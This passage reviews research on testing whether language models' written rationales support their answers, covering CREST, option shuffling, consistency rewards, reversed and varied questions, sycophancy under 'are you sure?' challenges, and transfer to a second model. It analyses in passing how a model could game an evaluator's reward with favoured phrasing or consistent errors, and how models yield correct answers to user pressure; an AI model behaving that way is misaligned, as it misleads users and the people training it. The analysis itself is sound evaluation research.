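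Another reason to doubt the filtering gain on ReClor is that filtering barely changed the training data. Rejection sampling used all 34,520 of Llama's correct-answer rationales, and the best filter removed only 224 of them. Such a small change would be unlikely to raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

However, filtering beat rejection sampling in all nine comparisons, which would happen only about once in 512 tries if filtering made no difference. This is decent evidence of a real effect, although the comparison slightly favours CREST. Rejection sampling is filtering with the tolerance t set to F, so trying several tolerances gives CREST several attempts, while rejection sampling gets one. Lee and colleagues chose their models on separate validation questions, which limits this advantage but may not remove it.

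### What the follow-up pairs add

The answer pairs alone would probably have improved the model, since learning from right and wrong answers is already a standard method. Lee and colleagues varied λ for Llama 3 8B on ReClor to see what the follow-up pairs contribute. The ReClor test set has an Easy part, whose questions have biases a model can exploit, and a Hard part with the rest. According to *KDASO* (2026), which describes the dataset, leading models at first did well on the Easy part and scored close to chance on the Hard part, while people did about equally well on both.

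As λ increased, accuracy rose on the Hard questions and tended to fall on the Easy ones. Overall accuracy was highest at λ = 0.6. Lee and colleagues conclude that the follow-up pairs make the model rely less on the biases in the Easy questions.

This is the most direct evidence that the follow-up score adds something beyond the final answer, because only the mixture of pairs changes. The explanation is also plausible, since a rationale that favours an option because the option sounds right gives the evaluator little reason to reject the other three, and so should tend to score lower. But the drop on Easy questions is a real loss, because a model that had simply become better at reasoning should still get them right. Training on the follow-up pairs may instead have replaced one way of answering with another. Without repeated runs, the best value of λ remains uncertain.

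### Whether the rationales themselves improved

Lee and colleagues checked the reasoning itself by having GPT-4o rate the rationales that each version of Llama 3 8B wrote for 100 questions from ReClor's validation set. GPT-4o rated the rationales from 1 to 5 on robustness (no contradictions or overlooked cases), correctness (of the final answer), and efficiency (no redundant steps).

| Training | Robustness | Correctness | Efficiency |
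|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 2.66 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Filtering | 2.92 | 3.28 | 3.29 |
| Filtering, then answer pairs only | 2.81 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Full CREST | 2.95 | 3.51 | 3.33 |

The results fit the argument for CREST. Training on answer pairs alone raised the correctness rating but lowered robustness by 0.11, as expected if rewarding answers also rewards poor reasoning. Adding the follow-up pairs then raised robustness by 0.14. These differences are small, and they come from ratings of only 100 rationales per model, with no measure of uncertainty. Full CREST and filtering alone differ by 0.03 on robustness, a total of three rating points across 100 rationales.

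Filtering improved robustness and efficiency the most. If the model that GPT-4o rated used the best tolerance for ReClor, dropping 224 of 34,520 rationales raised efficiency by 0.41. That would be at least as hard to believe as the gain in accuracy.

The ratings also depend on how GPT-4o grades. Its prompt includes the correct answer, so whether the model answered correctly may affect how GPT-4o rates the reasoning. In the one assessment that Lee and colleagues print, for a question about counterfeit money, GPT-4o gave the rationale 4 for robustness, partly because the rationale did not "examine each of the provided choices". It gave a similar criticism under efficiency, even though it found no unnecessary steps. A grader with this preference will favour rationales that discuss every option. Such rationales probably also do better on the follow-up questions, so the ratings are not a fully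 independent check.

Lee and colleagues also tested the trained models' rationales on follow-up questions from the validation set. The untrained Llama 3 8B was the evaluator for every model, as it had been for the training scores. Filtering improved follow-up accuracy over rejection sampling, and full CREST improved it over the untrained baseline as well.

Some improvement was likely, because CREST trains for follow-up accuracy and the test used the same evaluator as training. The result shows that the effect carries over to new questions, but not that the rationales contain better arguments, since a model could also raise its score by learning which phrases lead this evaluator to the right verdicts.

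More accurate answers would raise follow-up accuracy even if the rationales did not otherwise change, because even a consistent evaluator gets two verdicts wrong when a rationale supports a wrong option. With four options, a five-point rise in a model's accuracy would by itself raise its follow-up accuracy by 2.5 points. Using a different evaluator, or comparing only rationales that reach the right answer, would have been more informative.

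### Why training on answers alone did better on ReClor

CREST compared least favorably with answer-only training, in which the model learns only to name the correct option. On ReClor, Llama 3 8B reached 77.4% with answer-only training, about eight points more than with full CREST. For Gemma, the gap was about 12 points. Answer-only training also scored higher for Gemma on ARC-Challenge and CSQA and for Phi-2 on CSQA. CREST scored higher in the other three comparisons, by between one and two points.

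Answer-only training has also worked well for other researchers. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verified short answers, its accuracy on ReClor's validation questions rose from 55.4% to 73.8%.

Part of the explanation is that these models were not good at using rationales before training. Llama 3 8B initially scored 52.1% on ReClor when it answered directly and 45.7% when it reasoned first. Answer-only training also learns from every question in the training set, while self-training has no good example to learn from when all 16 rationales for a question lead to a wrong answer. The biases in ReClor's Easy questions could also help answer-only training, because a model that learns only answers is free to exploit them. Lee and colleagues don't give separate Easy and Hard results for the answer-only models, so it is unclear how much these biases matter.

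Other researchers have found that training on rationales often fails to help. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks with and without rationales written by GPT-3.5. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of them. They helped greatly in mathematics and also helped on ARC, where CREST beat answer-only training for two of its three models.

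Zhu and colleagues found that rationales tended to help more on harder tasks, judging difficulty partly by how poorly answer-only training did. The CREST results on ReClor fit this finding less well. Answer-only training did worst on ReClor for all three models, yet training on rationales fell furthest behind answer-only training there. One difference is that the models in CREST wrote their own rationales, while Zhu and colleagues used rationales written by a stronger model.

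Results also vary with the training method and the model. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that only one way of training with rationales consistently beat training on labels alone. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), which is about monitoring industrial equipment, leaving out the rationales reduced Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 5.2% but slightly improved Ministral-8B's.

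Lee and colleagues also applied their preference stage to the answer-only models. These models learned from the same kinds of rationale pairs but still answered directly at test time. Accuracy improved in all nine cases, and Llama 3 8B rose from 77.4% to 79.3% on ReClor. Preferences between rationales can therefore improve answers given without written reasoning. But the gain can't be credited to the follow-up score, because the training mixture contained both answer pairs and follow-up pairs, and they didn't test a version with answer pairs alone.

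Answer-only training is the simpler and better choice for someone who only wants correct answers to ReClor questions from one of these models. CREST is more relevant where people need to read the reasoning, or where the task is too hard to answer in one step. Its results support only the claim that, among methods that train a small model on its own rationales, using follow-up scores gives somewhat better accuracy.

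### Where these tests stand now

The CREST experiments used small models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer models are far more accurate. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as Llama 3 8B, on questions from ReClor's training set without training it on them. It answered 858 of 918 correctly, or 93%, and scored 96% on questions from ARC. The ReClor questions have been public for years, so some may have been in the model's original training data. Small size still limits some models. A reasoning model with 3.85 billion parameters, for example, scored only 56% on ReClor.

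Many of ReClor's questions come from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) reported that Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions of an official test correctly. The test dates from April 2025, after the training data cutoff of every model in the study. Five other large models scored between 92% and 99%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 53%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 99%. The Llama model wrote out its reasoning in the same format, but the reasoning was much less reliable.

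CREST would get little training signal from questions this easy for a model. If nearly every rationale reaches the right answer and the evaluator's verdicts are nearly always right, almost every rationale gets a full score. The filter then removes almost nothing, and there are few pairs of either kind. Applying the method to a current leading model would require much harder questions, or follow-up questions that test more than whether an option is correct.

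No one appears to have published a replication or direct extension of CREST. A related method, *CC-LEARN* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers across groups of questions that require the same reasoning but differ in surface details. Its strict test requires a model to answer at least five of six variants correctly. CC-LEARN checks whether a way of reasoning works on several problems, while CREST checks whether one written rationale supports several judgements about the same problem.

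A small experiment by Ku scores rationales more like CREST does. A rationale gets one point for each of the five options that it judges correctly itself, and another if its reason for that judgment matches the official explanation. Unlike in CREST, a rationale can't get full marks just by naming the answer, but someone has to supply expert explanations for every option. Ku used 209 such questions to train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these scores, then had it choose the best of five attempts at each question on the official test. The chosen attempts were right on 49 of the 77 questions, compared with 43 for a majority vote among the five attempts and 40 for the first attempt alone.

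## Other ways to question the same rationale

Asking about each option in turn is only one way to test a rationale. In general, the tester keeps all or part of the rationale fixed, changes the question, and checks the model's answers. Some changes, such as reordering the options, shouldn't affect the answer. Others produce a new question that the rationale should be enough to answer, such as whether a particular option is correct.

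### Comparing answers with a key or with each other

CREST's follow-up score is a label-checked reward, which counts the answers that match known correct ones. An agreement-only reward counts agreement among the model's own outputs, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a rationale leads the model to D both before and after the options are reordered. The rationale gets nothing from a label-checked reward but the full score from an agreement-only reward.

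Agreement-only rewards are attractive because they need no answer key. In *CLARity* (2025), for example, a small separate model identifies the option the reasoning supports. The reasoning model gets a penalty if that option differs from its final answer, or if the small model can't find a clear judgement in the reasoning. But a model that argues for a wrong option and then picks it gets no penalty.

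Many methods add the two kinds of reward together, so it helps to look at the terms separately.

### Shuffling the options

In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos. They found that the models' answers were often inconsistent with their reasoning. On MMVU, a video benchmark, 18.4% of one model's responses had correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, while only 2.5% were flawed positives, with wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer.

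Their method, ACRE, adds one step to GRPO. After the model writes a rationale and picks an option, ACRE shuffles the options and has the model answer again, given the same video, question and rationale. ACRE then adds a bonus to the ordinary reward that depends on both answers. The table's last column assumes an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct first answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaves out small rewards for format and length.

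| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

ACRE barely penalizes a lucky answer. If the first answer is correct and the second is wrong, the rationale loses only 0.1 of a possible 2 points. The bonus matters much more when the first answer is wrong and the second is correct, because a rationale that would have earned nothing now earns 0.9. This suits the problem Huang and colleagues found, in which good reasoning often ended in the wrong choice.

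The 0.3 rewards agreement alone, since a repeated wrong answer scores higher than two different wrong answers. Huang and colleagues tested this reward at different values, and accuracy on MMVU was 64.3% without it, 65.6% at 0.3 and 62.9% at 0.5. They suggest that a small reward for agreement stabilizes training, but the evidence is weak because there is only one figure per setting.

They also measured how often the model kept its answer after the shuffle. All three models in the table started with the same supervised training on written rationales, and two were then trained with reinforcement learning.

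| Training | MMVU | VideoMME | TempCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 31.4% | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 49.8% | 25.6% | 10.4% |
| Supervised, then ACRE | 74.6% | 29.6% | 17.3% |

Some of these rates are very low. VideoMME questions have four options, so a model that ignored the rationale and guessed would match its first answer about 25% of the time. The supervised model matched its first answer only half that often, so something was pulling it away from its earlier choice. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how the rationales end. Many close with a phrase like "the answer is (C)", but after the shuffle the letter C belongs to a different option. A model that copies the letter then changes its answer, even if the reasoning was sound.

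A model can fix this by naming the option instead of its letter, which would make its answers more stable without improving its reasoning. Some evidence suggests that this is part of what happened. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each rationale was consistent with its final answer. On MMVU, it judged 82.3% of rationales consistent after supervised training, 79.7% after GRPO and 82.8% after ACRE. ACRE reversed the drop from GRPO, but by this measure its rationales fitted their answers no better than those of the supervised model, which had changed its answer more than twice as often after a shuffle. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, consistency was higher after ACRE (87.5%) than after supervised training (85.2%).

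Accuracy rose by less than stability did. ACRE scored an average of 2.2 points higher than GRPO on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher on two mathematics benchmarks. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%, while VideoMME rose by only 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare settings for the bonus, so the 4.8-point gain probably slightly overstates the method's benefit, although even the worst setting they tried beat GRPO there. The second answer is short, so it adds only modestly to training time. In one comparison, training time rose by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours.

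### Cutting the rationale and finishing it again

Self-Consistency Sampling (SCS) keeps only the beginning of the rationale fixed. Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025). They developed it for multiple-choice questions about images, after finding that the multiple-choice format made training less effective. On a set of geometry problems, training with answer options raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while training without them raised it by 12.0.

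The model first writes a full rationale and answer. SCS then cuts off the end of the rationale, in most of the experiments keeping the first 80%, and adds some random noise to the image. The model continues from the cut and reaches a new answer. SCS does this four or eight times, with a different amount of noise each time, and counts how many distinct answers appear:

consistency reward = c · (N − |A|) / N

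Here N is the number of options, |A| is the number of distinct answers among the continuations, and c is the term's weight. SCS adds the term to an ordinary reward for a correct first answer.

The consistency reward depends only on how much the answers agree, because its formula does not use the correct answer. With four options and c = 1, a rationale that always leads to the same answer earns 0.75, whether that answer is right or wrong. A wrong rationale that leads to three different answers earns 0.25, so the reward favours consistent errors over inconsistent ones by half a point.

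The ordinary reward limits the harm. If a correct first answer earns 1 point, a rationale with a correct first answer gets at least 1 in total, and one with a wrong first answer gets at most 0.75. Rationales with correct first answers score higher as long as c is below 4/3. But the ordinary reward doesn't help on a question where every attempt is wrong. Suppose GRPO samples eight wrong attempts, of which four are stable (0.75) and four lead to three answers each (0.25). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the stable errors get an advantage of +1 and the unstable ones −1, and training would make the stable errors more likely. Making c smaller wouldn't change this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with c.

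Oddly, the published algorithm counts only the new answers. If the first answer is correct and every continuation leads to the same wrong option, the rationale still earns the maximum of 1.75.

Wang and colleagues justify the consistency term by assuming that flawed reasoning leads to varied answers, but it can also lead to consistent ones. They tested only whether sound reasoning leads to consistent answers. They chose 100 soundly reasoned solutions from each of six benchmarks, removed the final answer, and had the model finish each solution four times. The average number of distinct answers per solution was between 1.0 and 1.1.

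They tested SCS with four reinforcement learning algorithms on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Without SCS | With SCS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8 | 65.5 | 7.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9 | 62.9 | 2.0 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3 | 63.0 | 1.7 |
| GRPO | 63.6 | 64.5 | 0.9 |

RLOO gained the most from SCS, but it also had the lowest score to begin with. Without SCS, it scored below ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which reached 58.6, so some of the 7.7-point gain may reflect an unusually poor starting point. RLOO gained less on two other models, 3.2 points on a smaller version of Qwen and 1.6 on InternVL3-8B. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with SCS three times, the RLOO scores averaged 65.1, so the high result is reproducible, but they don't report repeated runs without SCS.

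The GRPO gain is less robust. Wang and colleagues tried six combinations of how much of the rationale to keep and how many continuations to sample. The scores ranged from 63.2 to 64.5, and two of the six were no better than plain GRPO. GRPO is the most widely used of these algorithms, so its small gain is probably a better guide than RLOO's to what SCS would add elsewhere.

The ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, used RLOO. Cutting the rationale short and continuing it without image noise gave 63.0, image noise alone gave 62.8, and both together gave 65.5. Accuracy was highest when SCS kept 80% of the rationale and sampled four continuations. Keeping more of it left too little room for the ending to change, so nearly every rationale looked consistent.

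For each of six benchmarks, Wang and colleagues checked the reasoning in 100 correctly answered solutions from the model before training and 100 from the model trained with SCS. The average number with flawed reasoning fell from 25.0 to 21.2, with a drop on every benchmark. Two language models that judged the same solutions found similar drops. However, a drop of this size in samples this small would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the consistency reward, because the earlier model had received no reinforcement learning. Even after training, about one in five correct answers still had flawed reasoning. Training took 17.2 hours with SCS and 12.5 without it, an increase of 38%.

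### Follow-up questions where there are no options

Shuffling only works on questions with answer options, and the SCS formula depends on the number of options. Lee and colleagues leave mathematics and open-ended questions to future work. Follow-up questions for such tasks have to come from the problem itself, and the main difficulty is often knowing the correct answers.

Paraphrases are the easiest case, since the original answer still applies. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) used them to train models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model answers several paraphrases of a question and earns a label-checked reward for matching the known answer and an agreement-only reward for giving similar answers to the other paraphrases. For open-ended answers, measuring word overlap worked better in training than requiring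 an exact match, which would treat two ways of writing the same date as different answers.

The model in that study writes a new response to each paraphrase. Giving it the original rationale each time would be an easy test, because a rationale that states the answer will lead to the same answer whatever the wording of the question.

Implied questions are about something that follows from the answer. For example, if two children have five apples between them, they have more than four, and they can't share them equally without cutting one. A program can work out the correct answers to many such questions from the original answer. This makes the responses easy to check, but like CREST's questions, implied questions require nothing from the rationale except its final answer. Questions about intermediate steps would test more of the reasoning, but someone would have to supply the correct intermediate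 results.

Reversed questions start from the answer and ask for something given in the original problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, give the example of Emma, who has two apples, and Jack, who has three. The original question asks for the total. The reversed one states that they have five apples together and that Emma has two, then asks how many Jack has. If a model had wrongly calculated a total of six, subtracting Emma's two would give Jack four apples, which contradicts the original problem. This check needs no answer key, because the number to recover is in the original question. It can still miss an error, for example if the model gets six by multiplying two by three and then divides six by two, which gives Jack the correct three apples.

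Chen and colleagues' method, RevThink, uses reversed questions to train a model, not to score fixed rationales. A large teacher model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes a rationale for each original question, then a reversed question and a rationale for that. The researchers keep an example if the first rationale reaches the known answer and the same teacher judges the two directions consistent. A smaller student model then learns to answer the original question, write the reversed one, and answer that too.

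Across eight datasets, RevThink raised the average accuracy of Mistral 7B from 50.6% to 63.2%, compared with 56.1% for training on the teacher's ordinary rationales alone. The results for Gemma 7B were similar. Training the student only to answer the reversed questions gave the lowest accuracy of the variants compared, sometimes lower than with no training. In mathematics, the gains were largest in subjects such as prealgebra and precalculus, while number theory showed no significant gain. Chen and colleagues attribute this to number theory problems being hard to invert. For example, knowing that a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 doesn't tell you the number.

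Reversed questions would be awkward for scoring a fixed rationale. In arithmetic, the rationale for the original problem usually includes Jack's three apples, so the evaluator could copy the answer from it. Outside mathematics, the reversed question may be about a different topic. For example, one original question is which of four events is a physical change, and the answer is breaking a glass. The teacher's reversed question is what causes a glass to break, which a good rationale about physical changes need not explain.

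Changing the numbers in a problem avoids both difficulties, but it requires new answers. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaces the constants in competition problems with variables. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, which consists of four diamonds with a total area of 8. Replacing each 1 with *a* gives an area of 8*a*², so the answer for *a* = 3 is 72. People derived and checked each general solution by hand, and a program could then calculate the answer for any permitted value.

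Yao and colleagues gave models up to five versions of each problem and counted a problem as solved only if the model got every version right. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, one 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, Light-R1-7B-DS, fell from 78.6% on the originals to 54.9% under this strict rule. They interpret such drops as a sign that models overfit to particular numbers. But the model still answered 75.8% of the individual versions correctly, so most of its drop came from the strict scoring. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B is more convincing evidence of overfitting, since it fell from 36.9% on the originals to 22.7% on the individual versions and 2.0% under the strict rule. DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 100% to 96.4% under the strict rule.

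VAR-MATH has the model solve every version from scratch. The results would be harder to interpret if an evaluator worked from a fixed rationale written for a = 1, because it would have to redo the calculation with the new number and could make its own mistakes. *CC-LEARN* avoids much of this problem by having the model write its reasoning as a short program. The method turns a question about whether two particular films are both documentaries involving Iraq into a template with blanks for the films, the type of film and the country. The model writes one program for the template, which then runs on six versions of the question. A second model looks up the individual facts and refuses any request that amounts to asking the whole question.

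The program earns 0.2 points for each version it answers correctly, with further points for breaking the question into several lookups and a penalty for refused ones. This label-checked reward has an advantage over CREST's because the correct answer can differ between versions, so a program that simply returns "yes" fails on some of them. However, the method requires new questions, which don't come with established answers. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the questions, three large models cross-checked the answers, and people verified some of the results.

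On ARC-Challenge, the share of programs that answered at least five of the six versions correctly rose from 13.6% before training to 22.0% when the accuracy reward required at least four correct versions. Rewarding each correct answer separately worked about as well, at 20.8% (both results have a margin of 3.6 points). The improvement therefore seems to come from training on many versions, and rewarding consistency across them seems to matter less.

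| Follow-up question | Does it need a new correct answer? | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled options | No | The original answer key |
| Paraphrase | No | The original answer key |
| Implied question | Yes | A program, if the answer follows from the original one |
| Reversed question | Yes | The original problem in simple arithmetic, otherwise a teacher model |
| Changed numbers | Yes | A general solution that people derive and check |
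| Changed facts | Yes | Several large models, with human checks |

### When a user asks "are you sure?"

When a user challenges an answer, the model is free to add to its reasoning, find a mistake and change its answer, unlike with the follow-up questions above. In a shuffling test, a changed answer is always a bad sign, because shuffling gives the model no reason to change it. After a challenge, a changed answer is bad if the first one was right and good if it was wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", in which a model gives up a correct answer without new information, from "rational updating", in which evidence leads it to correct a wrong one.

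In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both kinds of change in four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and was then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It could write a reply before giving its final answer, and the results depended heavily on the length of that reply. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 MMLU questions.

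| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

When the model was allowed to reason at greater length, it abandoned more of its right answers but corrected many more of its wrong ones. A test that counted only abandoned right answers would have scored the short replies higher.

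Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, k is the share of right answers it abandons and c is the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · c − a · k

This is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%, which is above the model's initial accuracy of 66%. A model that is already right 95% of the time would have to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

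Newer models respond to challenges very differently. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged six commercial models on arithmetic problems with known answers. Under most of the politely worded challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% without a challenge. Most of the replies with calculations ended on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user mildly asserted the opposite answer, Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

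Huang and Zhang also tested how a written derivation affects Sonnet's response to a challenge, by replacing its first response with their own text. A challenge made Sonnet 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to abandon the right answer when this text was a full, correct derivation, and 17 to 32 points more likely when it gave only the result. A derivation with one corrupted step similarly made Sonnet less likely to abandon a wrong answer when users disputed it without proposing another, though Sonnet still corrected many of these errors. The effect of the correct derivation was unclear on a fresh set of problems, so it may not be general.

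A reward for standing by an earlier answer depends only on agreement between the two answers, so it would teach the model to defend its mistakes as well as its correct answers. A version that checks the final answer against a label would reward the model for ending on the correct answer, whether or not it changed its mind.

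## Whether another model can use the rationale

In CREST, the model that writes a rationale also answers the follow-up questions about it, which may make the test too easy. The model can fill gaps in its rationale because it still has whatever knowledge it relied on when it skipped a step. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, discuss a 1989 competition problem that illustrates this. It asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. The key step is that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 equals (n² + 3n + 1)², so the square root is n² + 3n + 1, or 784 + 84 + 1 = 869 when n is 28. A model that has memorized 869 could write a few lines of aimless algebra, read them back, and still give the right answer. Unless those lines contained the key step, they would be little help to a model that hasn't memorized the answer.

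A rationale transfers when a second model reads all or part of it and reaches the correct answer. Transfer is therefore a test of whether the useful reasoning is in the text. But the second model can also succeed without using the reasoning, if the text states the answer or the model already knows it. Much of the research on transfer is about separating these cases.

### Rewarding a rationale that another model can finish

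Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned transfer into a training reward. (This is a different team from the one behind CREST.) Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward (RLTR), adds a second model to ordinary GRPO training:

1. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a full solution to a mathematics problem.
2. A program cuts the solution at a random point and keeps the first 30% to 90%.
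3. The evaluator, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the problem and the kept part, then writes the rest. Training never changes this model.
4. The program compares both final answers with the known correct one.

A correct answer from the writer earns 0.1 and a correct answer from the evaluator earns 1, with a further reward for proper formatting. Leaving the formatting aside, the possible rewards are:

| Writer's answer | Evaluator's answer | Reward |
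|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

These weights penalize lucky answers much more than the weights in ACRE, the option-shuffling method. A right answer gets almost no reward if the evaluator can't reproduce it, and a solution that starts well gets nearly full reward even if it makes a mistake in its last line. But the reward for any single solution is noisy because the evaluator finishes it only once, with some randomness in its choice of words.

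Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues compared RLTR with training on the outcome reward alone. They tested on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024, which has 30 harder ones. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and measured the average accuracy of a single solution and the accuracy of a majority vote, which takes the most common of the 64 answers.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Outcome reward | RLTR |
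|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Single solution | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| MATH-500 | Majority vote | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Single solution | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Majority vote | 16.7 | 18.9 | 21.1 |

Single-solution accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 0.8 points. The gain may be only 0.2, because the paper's comparison of reward weights gives a score of 76.8 for the outcome reward alone. Majority-vote accuracy rose by 2 points, or ten problems. The paper's abstract gives 3.6 points, but that matches the result for a vote among 16 solutions. On AIME, the majority vote improved by less than one problem.

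RLTR's clearer advantage is training speed. It reached 76.8% on MATH-500 after 60 steps, while training with the outcome reward took 100 steps to reach 76.2%. Each RLTR step took only about 7% more computation.

The choice of evaluator made a large difference:

| Evaluator | MATH-500, single solution | MATH-500, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6 | 82.8 |
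| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.0 | 82.0 |

With the Llama evaluator, RLTR did worse than the outcome reward on both measures. A Qwen model wrote the rationales, so it may have learned to write in a way that suits closely related models. Or the Llama model may be weaker at mathematics and often fail to finish even a good solution. Either way, a rationale that one evaluator can use may be of little use to another.

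Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.2 3B as the evaluator. Compared with the outcome reward, RLTR lowered single-solution accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.0% to 45.0% but raised majority-vote accuracy from 59.8% to 63.4%.

Both results can be true because a vote is correct whenever the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model always solves problem A but solves problem B 40% of the time, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer to B. Its average accuracy is 70%, but a vote gets only A right. A second model that solves A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time, with its errors scattered over many answers, averages 60% but gets both right by voting. Someone taking a single answer from the Llama model would have done better with the outcome reward.

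These figures are only indirect evidence that the reasoning improved. The paper's direct evidence is a pair of solutions to one problem, both with the right answer. In the outcome-trained model's solution, one line goes back to the variables j and k after the model has replaced them with n, a slip that most readers would notice and keep reading.

RLTR also doesn't check whether the kept part of a solution already states the answer. If a model reaches its answer 60% of the way through and spends the rest checking it, an evaluator shown the first 80% sees the answer. Solutions from the RLTR model transferred better at every cut tested, even when the evaluator saw only the first 10%. An opening that short is less likely to contain the answer, but the reward encourages the model to state its answer early.

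A related method, *Agon* (Beliaev, 2026), rewards the reader of a solution. Two models take turns, with one drafting a solution and the other reading a summary of it before solving the same problem. The reader gets a bonus if it answers correctly and the draft was wrong. Beliaev describes this as implicit grading of the reasoning, but the drafter's reward depends only on its answer and format, so the drafter gets nothing extra for helping the reader.

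### When the text gives the answer away

Answer leakage occurs when a rationale helps an evaluator only because it states the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of transfer leakage explains. Three models wrote rationales for problems from AIME, MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions with up to ten options) and ZebraLogic (grid puzzles solved from a list of clues). Four weaker models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, then read the rationales.

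With the full rationale, the weaker models scored almost as well as the models that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. The smallest evaluator, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 16% of the AIME problems on its own, so these results alone would suggest that it learned a great deal from the rationales.

Cheng and colleagues then split each rationale into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. At each stage, they had the evaluator answer at once and, in a separate test, let it continue the reasoning before answering. They recorded when the evaluator first got the right answer and when that answer first appeared in the text.

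| Problems | First success came before the text gave the full answer: evaluator answers at once | Evaluator can reason first |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not reported |

On AIME, evaluators that had to answer immediately were mostly copying. In 94.5% of cases, their first success came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. The four evaluators also performed almost identically at each stage, as expected if success depended on whether the answer was there to copy. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the text stated the answer.

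A program detected leaks on AIME by searching the rationale for the correct whole number standing alone. A number such as 80 can appear in a calculation long before the model derives it as the answer, so the program may have placed some leaks too early. This would make the 94.5% figure too high and the 88.1% figure too low.

However, some of the early successes may not be due to the rationale, because the evaluators could solve between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems without it. Cheng and colleagues therefore examined 494 cases in which the evaluator failed without help but succeeded before the answer appeared in the rationale. A language model judged what the partial rationale had contributed. In 48% of these cases it mainly set up an approach, such as defining the losing positions in a game about removing tokens. In 47% it had already made concrete progress, such as reducing a condition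 on three numbers to a simpler equation. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so these percentages are approximate, but partial rationales clearly can help in both ways.

On MMLU-Pro, the evaluators' own knowledge mattered more. Their scores differed before they read any of the rationale, and their ranking stayed roughly the same until near the end. ZebraLogic falls in between because its answers have many parts. Evaluators that had to answer immediately first succeeded after seeing an average of 83% of the correct grid entries, compared with 38% for those that could reason further.

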